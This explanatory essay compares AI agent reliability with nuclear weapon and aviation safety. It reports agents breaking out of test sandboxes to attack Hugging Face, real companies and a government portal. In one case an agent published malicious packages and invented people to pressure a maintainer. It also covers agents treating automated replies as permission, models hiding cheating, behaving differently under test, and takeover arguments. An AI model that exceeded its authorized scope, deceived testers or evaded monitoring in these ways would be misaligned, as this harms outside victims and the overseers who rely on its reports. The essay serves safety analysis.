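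The next day agents got out again by another route. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

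OpenAI noticed the attack eight days after it began and 54 days after its staff first saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. This left out the earlier weeks, when someone might have stopped the agents before the attack.

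OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The earliest dated from April, about three months before Anthropic discovered it. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

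All six runs took place in tests built by Irregular, a security company. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four runs, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

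In September, Anthropic reported a wider search that covered four incidents, all in the same partner's tests, and found no others as serious. OpenAI (2026) said Irregular had told it on July 29 that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Irregular had also reported related incidents involving other laboratories. One company's mistake was therefore a common cause of failure for several developers.

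AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour.

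Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The runs were not independent, though, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that other agents found and used.

At least one incident involved a government website, Australia's Medicare statistics portal. In late September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal and opened public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Help Net Security did not report when the break-in happened, so the detection delay cannot be calculated from that account.

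The delays in the table depended mostly on whether somebody was watching. AISI caught its agents within days through general network monitoring, although it admits that it had no monitoring designed for the tests. Anthropic's records showed the break-ins, but nobody noticed until the company had a reason to look. Monitoring what agents write is also imperfect. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat, and that the models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning or admit it when asked.

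### Testing whether an agent stays in scope

Nobody controls the conditions in real incidents, so AISI built a simulation based on such incidents. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult hacking challenge, has already failed several times and seems to have internet access. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no attack could reach anyone. The researchers switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

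The researchers counted how often an agent went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outside software project. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, although they tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent finished trying, so the true rates may be higher. Part of the difference between the models may reflect skill, because a less capable agent attempting the same attack is more likely to get stuck.

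For ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to take unsanctioned actions, the researchers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. Runs with unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Anthropic similarly said of its own incidents that clear instructions about scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Still, an agent that ignores a plain prohibition in about one run in twelve is far from reliable.

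The researchers' main worry about their results is that Astra may have acted differently because it recognized that it was in a simulation. Astra often discussed in its reasoning whether parts of the environment were real. The researchers think this may account for some of the attacks but still find the behaviour concerning.

OpenAI reports the opposite trend. It says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true because OpenAI used the kind of work its staff normally give the model, while AISI combined an almost impossible task, repeated failure and an open connection. The two tests resemble a warhead's normal and abnormal environments, where a warhead's safety in storage is little evidence of its safety in a crash.

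OpenAI then shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also links the decision to the behaviour AISI had found.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach the public. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that, without its public safeguards, the model broke into AISI's most difficult simulated network in all 12 attempts. This tests whether an agent can do what the tester asks, which is the "always" half of the requirement, but provides no evidence that the agent would leave other networks alone.

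### How the rates compare with nuclear limits

None of the agents' measured rates comes close to the Walske limit of one in a million for accidents.

| Test | Runs in which agents exceeded their scope | Multiple of the one-in-a-million limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated | 29.2% | 292,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated | 6.3% | 63,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten scenarios, explicit scope | 4 of 49 | 82,000 |
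| AISI's runs with live internet | 10 of 122 | 82,000 |
| Anthropic's reviewed runs | 6 of 141,006 | 43 |

Anthropic's figure looks much better mainly because its denominator includes every run in which a model could have got online, and in most of those runs the model probably never found an open connection. The other tests gave the agent a real or simulated opening every time.

The consequences are also very different. Walske's limit concerns an explosion that could destroy a city, while the worst of AISI's real cases ended with a volunteer rejecting some code. One-in-a-million reliability would be excessive for preventing failures that mild. But the same agents can do much more damage if they gain access to the systems of a hospital or power company, and the failure rates do not show what share of failures would cause serious harm.

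A strict limit would be easier to check for agents than for warheads in one respect, because testers could run the necessary three million trials in simulation without destroying anything. OpenAI's 54,000 simulated tasks would support a limit of about one in 18,000 if none had produced a failure. However, simulated results may not hold in real use, because an agent may behave differently if something in its surroundings suggests a test. A strong link behaves the same way in a test fire as in a real fire of the same temperature.

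### Whether it is the same dilemma

Unlike the unique signal that authorizes a warhead, the ordinary-language instruction that authorizes an agent is open to interpretation. A user who tells an agent to "find the hidden file" has not specified which computers it may search, and no user could list every action that a long task might require.

In the ten scenarios that most often led Astra to ask for permission, it asked to do something specific in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply was an automatic message, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and in 44% of runs Astra took this as approval. Sometimes it did so after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A strong link in a nuclear weapon must not open for a signal that merely resembles the right one.

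An agent's authorization also depends on what it believes about its situation. Anthropic's models had permission to attack everything in a simulation, and their instructions wrongly implied that everything they could reach was simulated. Three models reacted differently as signs of the mistake accumulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself again that the environment was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend, and AISI's results for OpenAI's models suggest the opposite.

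The always and never requirements conflict more sharply for agents in some ways. A warhead need not work after a crash, but an agent is still expected to work when conditions are bad. It is most likely to exceed its scope on difficult tasks with many obstacles, which are also the tasks on which users most want it to keep trying. AISI and OpenAI both list persistence among the causes of their incidents.

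Developers can take some of the decision away from the agent by limiting which computers it can reach, much as the barrier in a warhead keeps energy out whatever its source. AISI is now building such network controls, and it advises against containment that relies on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. But a warhead's barrier has to withstand lightning and fire, whereas OpenAI's agents searched for ways through and found several. That makes them more like the saboteur with a manual than like an accident, and the Walske limits never covered sabotage.

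The "always" requirement is much easier to relax for AI than for nuclear weapons. If a country's missiles failed to launch, its deterrent might collapse. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, the company may lose a sale, and the user can rephrase the question or try a competitor. An agent that is unsure can stop and ask, which delays the task by a few minutes. This suggests that developers should accept mistaken refusals far more often than nuclear planners could accept failed launches, at least for the most dangerous requests. Commercial pressure works against this, because users see every refusal but rarely see the harm a refusal prevented.

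Some refusals do more harm than losing a sale. A hospital's security staff might need an AI system to analyse malicious code during an attack, and a strict filter could turn them away because their request looks like an attacker's. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI combined tighter restrictions on high-risk security help with an extra security review for those who want broader access. This is close to a permissive action link, since it unlocks access for people who have passed a check instead of judging each request by its wording. It restrains outsiders, but an agent working for an approved user can still go beyond what that user intended.

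Developers need somebody to answer when an agent asks whether to proceed. The two-person rule works because the second officer is present and can say no. AISI's simulated agents had only a program that always told them to proceed, which is standard in such tests. Replacing the program with a person would help, but a company running thousands of agents would need enough people to keep up with their questions, as Waymo learned during the San Francisco power cut.

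## What frequent small failures reveal about rare large ones

A developer that watches millions of conversations sees small failures every day and can fix many of them. These fixes also help prevent a disaster if the disaster would be a more severe version of the everyday failures. If it would have separate causes, the developer could fix small failures for years without making it any less likely.

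### Trial and error against anticipation

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning from mistakes as a general policy towards risk. In a passage quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, he contrasted "trial and error" with "trial without error". Under trial and error, people try things, see what goes wrong and get better at recovering, which he called resilience. Trial without error relies on anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because avoiding change is also risky, but he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

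In a letter dated April 1, 1979, four days after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky denied that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all (*Trial Without Error*, 1979). He thought accidents showed that risk is part of life.

In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) observed that most decisions are reactions to something that has already happened. But they argued that people would have to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover" if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe.

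Nuclear planners treat accidental detonation in roughly this way. The Walske limits of 1968 are a numerical form of anticipation, set without waiting for a warhead to go off by accident. People disagree about which of Wildavsky's two situations applies to AI.

### How use removes faults

Software engineers use the term "reliability growth" for the improvement that comes from finding and fixing faults. Suppose a program has 1,110 faults. Ten of them each cause one failure per 1,000 uses, a hundred each cause one per 100,000, and a thousand each cause one per 10 million. Together they cause about 11 failures per 1,000 uses.

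After 10,000 uses, the engineers have almost certainly seen and fixed all ten of the common faults, but only about ten of the hundred less common ones and one of the thousand rare ones. They have removed only 2% of the faults, but the failure rate has fallen elevenfold, to about one in 1,000. Another elevenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much use.

Edward Adams of IBM found a similar imbalance in large software products in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). About a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running time. Such a fault hardly matters on one computer, but if 5,000 customers run the program, it causes a failure about once a year.

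Reliability growth greatly reduces the total number of failures because it removes the common faults first. But if one of the thousand rare faults in the example is catastrophic, the first 10,000 uses have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and they would do so by causing the catastrophe.

### The case for learning by deployment

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, instead describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress comes in a leap, developers can prepare only by treating weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from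 the current one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI also expects gradual releases to give society time to adapt.

OpenAI qualified the argument by calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also said that some future models might be too risky for general release, and that it might test those in secure settings or limit them to trusted users.

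Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought these qualifications were not enough. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would reverse the burden of proof the Drell panel wanted for warheads, which required anyone claiming a weapon was safe to prove it.

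OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a practical example of iterative deployment. A limited group of staff using a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for its approach. But the post appeared on July 20, 2026, the day after OpenAI noticed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the same approach had not prevented a more serious failure.

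In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organizations to give AI systems consequential decisions only after the systems have proved reliable in less critical work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. On this view, a system that took its instructions dangerously literally would fail a low-stakes test long before anyone gave it control of something important.

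They favor resilience, by which they mean acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a weakness in one widely shared model would expose every application built on it. They exclude military AI from their analysis and compare AI accidents to those of nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons.

Resilience works only if someone has invested in it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses why governments have been reluctant to do so. Their argument against stricter controls is therefore stronger for a well-prepared society than for the present one.

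### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the opposing case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But he argues that once an AI system is capable of killing everyone, its first serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it, so developers must get safety right on the "first critical try". He expects that people would solve the problem within a century if they had unlimited retries.

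Yudkowsky gives several reasons why lessons from weaker systems may not apply to more capable ones. Developers cannot train a system to avoid lethal acts by letting it commit them and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Some problems may also appear only in more capable systems. His main example is a system that behaves well to deceive its testers. If this problem first appears at a typical point among such problems, about half of the others will appear after it.

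Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this would help only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, produced them, and found solutions that still worked on the real ones. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks are one such attempt, though they copied past incidents.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two claims in Yudkowsky's argument. The first is that people cannot learn from an unrecoverable failure, which is true by definition and often no reason to worry. Somebody who drinks from a bottle of water would not get a second chance if it were poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have learned enough from similar but less dangerous attempts. The second, worrying claim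 is that with AI, nobody can learn enough from such attempts, for example because the systems work against the people studying them.

Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first moment when AI systems could take over the world if they tried. One system might be able to do it alone, or several might coordinate. Several might also do it without coordinating, by all seeking power at about the same time, which would be a common-cause failure. People might contain separate attempts that came months apart, but might not if a war or a visible first attempt set them all off within days. A critical try is therefore partly a result of how much power people give to AI, and Carlsmith wants to ensure that no single system is ever able to take over.

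In a later reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong (quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*). The complaint has some force, because an argument that dismissed all evidence from weaker systems could not be refuted until it was too late. But parts of Yudkowsky's case can be tested now. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour, although they regard it as an engineering problem.

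*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that the safety methods used on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to handle the change from each model to the next. It adds that the sharp jump in capability Yudkowsky expected has not yet come. A commenter replied that danger can jump even when capability rises steadily, because one slightly better model will be the first that can fool its tests. Another commenter thought Anthropic was expressing less confidence in its safety reports with each generation.

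### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests:

| Premise | Learning by use | First critical try |
|---|---|---|
| Developers learn from small failures | Yes | Yes |
| Some failures would be unrecoverable | Possibly, but speculative for AI takeover | Yes, and likely on the present course |
| Capability rises gradually | Yes | Perhaps, but danger may still arrive suddenly |
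| Large failures share causes with small ones | Mostly | Often not |
| Systems reveal their faults in time | Yes, if people keep looking | Not once they can hide them |

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Suppose one fault causes both small and large failures, and only one failure in 1,000 is large. If engineers find and fix the fault after a dozen failures, there is about a 99% chance that none of the dozen was large. In that case, they have removed the cause of large failures before one happened. If large failures have a separate cause, fixing this fault doesn't prevent them.

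### Heinrich's triangle

Industrial safety specialists have argued about this premise for almost a century. Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. People usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich was describing accidents of the same kind, in which the severity of the injury depends largely on luck. A worker who slips on an oily floor may get up unhurt or fracture his skull, and cleaning the floor prevents both outcomes.

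Heinrich's triangle alone doesn't prove that small and large accidents share a cause, because small accidents are more frequent than large ones almost everywhere. Scratched bumpers in car parks outnumber deaths in high-speed motorway crashes, for example, but parking lessons would not prevent those crashes. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, also pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, because they no longer seem to exist.

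A better test is whether workplaces with more small accidents later have more deaths. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore ran this test in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), using 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments. Those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. But whether the data formed a triangle depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity.

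In some other industries, frequent small failures have coincided with fewer deaths. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared American airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more minor incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. In Finnish construction, according to Saloniemi and Oksanen's *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), deaths tended to be more common in years when the overall accident rate was lower. Differences in reporting may explain some of this, since a careful company may record more of its small mistakes.

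The Texas City refinery explosion of March 2005, which killed 15 people, shows what can happen when managers judge the risk of a disaster by the wrong small failures. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that the refinery's owner, BP, had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Managers could learn very little about the pressure in a distillation tower from a decline in slips and cuts.

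The triangle therefore seems to hold only among accidents of the same kind. Many flattering answers from a chatbot are poor evidence about whether an AI agent will break into a computer network. Small breaches of an agent's authorized scope are probably better evidence, because AISI and OpenAI blamed persistence for some of the serious breaches in 2026. An agent that works around a minor obstacle without permission may be showing the same persistence as one that attacks an outside company.

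### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict from a small test whether a model would do something dangerous when given far more requests.

Instead of recording pass or fail, they measured the chance that a model would comply with a request, which they called the request's elicitation probability. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still comply once in 10,000 tries, and a single refusal doesn't reveal this. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests for instructions. They tested the requests on two Claude models and on the base versions of both.

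Asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so in most experiments the researchers chose one harmful answer, or one revealing keyword within it, and directly calculated how likely the model was to produce it.

They then drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and kept the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns described by extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century. The researchers assumed one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution. They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plotted it against the logarithm of the share of requests that scored at least as high. If the assumption holds, the highest scores lie close to a straight line, so the researchers fitted a line and extended it to requests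 rarer than any in the test.

The line has a simple consequence. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor. The numbers below are invented, with the factor set at 0.75:

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst request succeeds on one try | How known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 | Extrapolated |
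| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Extrapolated |
| 1 million | 1 in 18 | Extrapolated |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure. But the trend in their failure probabilities shows that a million requests would probably include one that causes a failure fairly often.

The researchers checked their forecasts against requests they held back. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A few forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands, although most of these seem to involve probabilities so small that the absolute error hardly mattered. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve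 to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

The team also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 real answers per request. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would succeed on more than half of its tries.

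In a different experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant. They measured whether any of these instructions made the model choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where nothing in the test had yet produced a bad choice. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do with real tools.

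These results suggest that rare failures share causes with common near-failures, at least within one type of behaviour. The request that works is an extreme case among similar requests that almost never work. But the method forecasts how often a failure will happen, not how severe it will be. Researchers also have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so they can't use the method to find failures that nobody has thought of.

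Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about a thousand times larger than their test sets, but a popular model handles billions of requests. They expect the trend to continue but could not check it at the scale of billions. They also assumed that later requests resemble the tested ones, although attackers adapt and users find new uses.

A rare combination of circumstances would also break the trend. Suppose one request in a million has a feature that makes the model misbehave every time. A test of 1,000 requests has only a 0.1% chance of including such a request, and if it doesn't, the ten highest scores would not reveal that the feature exists. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on risk assessment, calls such unfortunate combinations "unexampled events" when they occur in systems that engineers have tested and analysed thoroughly. Perrow's normal accidents similarly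 come from interactions that nobody foresaw.

### New versions and recognized tests

A clean record is evidence about the version of a system that produced it. Suppose a model has gone three million uses without a particular failure, which supports a failure rate below about one in a million. The developer then releases an update that has a 1% chance of having raised the rate to one in 1,000. The average chance of failure on the next use is about 11 in a million, almost all of it from the chance that the update was bad.

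About 3,000 uses without a failure would largely rule out an increase that large, and a popular service could reach that number within minutes. The developer would need another three million uses to show by use alone that the rate is again below one in a million. Frequent use restores confidence quickly after an update, but only for failures common enough to show up, and the evidence comes from people who are already using the new version. Nuclear laboratories face a milder form of this problem when they rebuild a warhead, as with the W68, but they do it once in decades rather than several times a year.

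Tests also provide weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose it recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. A clean record of 3,000 tests then counts as only 300, and the zero-failure bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognizes every test, the record is no evidence about its behaviour in real use. Nobody knows the true share, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Tests can also overstate the failure rate if a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real, as GPT-6 Astra may have done.

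Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders have the advantage here because they can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. That may be true, but it would have to be shown for each model. A model is less likely to treat real use as a test, but a deceptive model could still behave well in ordinary conversations and misbehave only when it gets an opportunity that those conversations never offer. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

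### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers faced the limits of testing when computers began to fly passenger aircraft. Certification rules allow the most critical systems about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why testing cannot demonstrate such a low rate.

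Their argument uses a simple formula. If engineers start with no other knowledge of a program and it runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have a 99% chance, it would need to have run for 99,000 hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini added that reliability growth runs into diminishing returns long before failure rates become very low.

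Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because testing could not establish that the programs fail independently. Sandia has the same difficulty with a pair of strong links. In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), 27 versions of one program, each written by a different programmer, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

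AI services accumulate far more exposure than Butler and Finelli anticipated. If 1.2 billion people each used a chatbot for two and a half hours a week, it would accumulate three billion hours of use every week. That doesn't solve the problem, because the exposure comes after release, when a catastrophic failure would harm the public. It also provides evidence only about failures that somebody would notice, and only under the same conditions. Three billion hours of homework help and recipes provide almost no evidence about an agent with access to a hospital's control systems.

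### Learning from very few events

Nuclear organizations never had enough accidents to estimate a rate, so they had to learn in other ways. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes several. An organization can examine a single event in detail, with many observers and several interpretations. It can also study near misses, which the paper calls near-histories, and imagine or simulate events that never happened.

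The nuclear laboratories learned from both accidents and deliberate tests. After the Goldsboro crash, engineers traced each bomb's arming sequence switch by switch, so one accident showed how several supposedly independent parts had behaved. Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components on purpose and kept the results in their "burned board room". A single test explosion of the W80 at low temperature overturned the judgment that the warhead was sound.

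Engineers could learn so much from one event because they were testing an explanation, not estimating a frequency. A single case can refute the claim that safeguards fail independently, or that a warhead works at low temperature. But 32 accidents are too few to confirm that something happens less than once in a million accidents.

It is also easier to draw the wrong lesson from only a few events. March and colleagues note that when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline may see evidence of danger or evidence that its pilots can handle it. The dispute between Parker Jones and Michael Maggelet over Goldsboro is of this kind. An organization's members may also agree on the wrong lesson. March and colleagues therefore distinguish reliable learning, in which members share a stable interpretation, from valid learning, which improves their ability to predict and control what happens.

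Secrecy made the nuclear sample smaller than it had to be. AI developers, by contrast, collect so many records that nobody looks at most of them closely, which helps to explain why Anthropic took months to notice its models' break-ins.

AISI's simulations combine the two approaches. They start from a few real incidents, but researchers can run them many times and get a failure rate as well as an account of how the failures happen. Sandia could not crash bombers repeatedly to measure how often the switch held.

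## Safety management under rare use and under constant use

An organization that almost never uses a dangerous machine has to settle most safety questions in advance, while one that uses it constantly can also learn from what goes wrong, provided that people report problems and someone has the power to act on them. The American nuclear arsenal is a well-developed example of the first approach, and commercial aviation is one of the second. AI developers began to copy parts of both in 2026, mostly after their agents had attacked outside organizations.

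### How the nuclear system gives permission

The Department of Energy builds American warheads and the armed forces keep them, so every weapon changes hands before anyone can deploy it. Under a Department of Defense manual (1996), whose details may since have changed, no service could take custody of a weapon until the Secretary of Defense had approved safety rules for it. A service could make the rules stricter but couldn't relax them on its own. Crews had to wait for approval before using a new procedure, and the service had to recertify equipment after a significant modification.

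Specialists in Nuclear Weapon System Safety Groups drafted the rules and reviewed each system throughout its life. According to the department's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), they received two kinds of launch analysis, one covering how a person could deliberately launch a weapon without orders and the other covering how a launch could happen by accident. Analysts had to cover the missile, the launcher and the support equipment, and update their work whenever the system changed. But the groups belonged to the armed services, so they were not independent of the organizations that wanted the weapons.

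The manual also told the services to minimize the weapons' exposure to fires, crashes and other abnormal environments. Ending airborne alert in 1968 had reduced that exposure on a large scale.

The same documents show the system's weaknesses. The department admitted that nobody had extensively tested combinations of abnormal environments, although Goldsboro and Bunker Hill had involved such combinations. It restricted the unauthorized-launch analyses to people with a strict "need to know". It wanted the best available safety technology only where cost and operational feasibility allowed. A weapon that failed the safety standards could stay in service if the military took other measures to keep operations safe, which helps explain why older weapons went so long without modern electrical safety.

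Secrecy can also harm the people it is supposed to serve. Hatz cites a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the early nuclear years that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations. The Sandia engineers who had never seen the military's long list of accidents are an example.

### How airlines learn from flights

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

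The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to describe mistakes and close calls. NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the people who read the reports have no power to punish those who write them. NASA removes the names before it shares anything, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, that number doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, but the reports show what kinds of mistakes people are making.

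The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents. It can't fine anyone or write rules, and its final report can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. It sends recommendations to the FAA, which can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or ground every aircraft of a type. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the next day the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

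The FAA had been much slower in 2018, which shows that a regulator with good data can still decide to wait. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia, its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, a second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after China and the European Union had.

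Airlines and regulators usually count accidents per departure. The International Civil Aviation Organization counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures, up from 1.87 the year before. Most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a ten-hour flight is only slightly more likely to have one than a one-hour flight. Counting accidents per mile would make long-haul airlines look safer than they are. AI developers could count accidents per message, per task or per hour of work, and they haven't agreed on a unit.

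Aviation relies on advance review as well as trial and error. A manufacturer must persuade the regulator that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. Experience in service then reveals problems that certification missed.

### What AI developers must report

Legislators have begun to build the reporting part of such a system for AI. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. A code of practice that most large developers have signed sets deadlines from two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other kinds of harm. The Act will also require reporting for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems.

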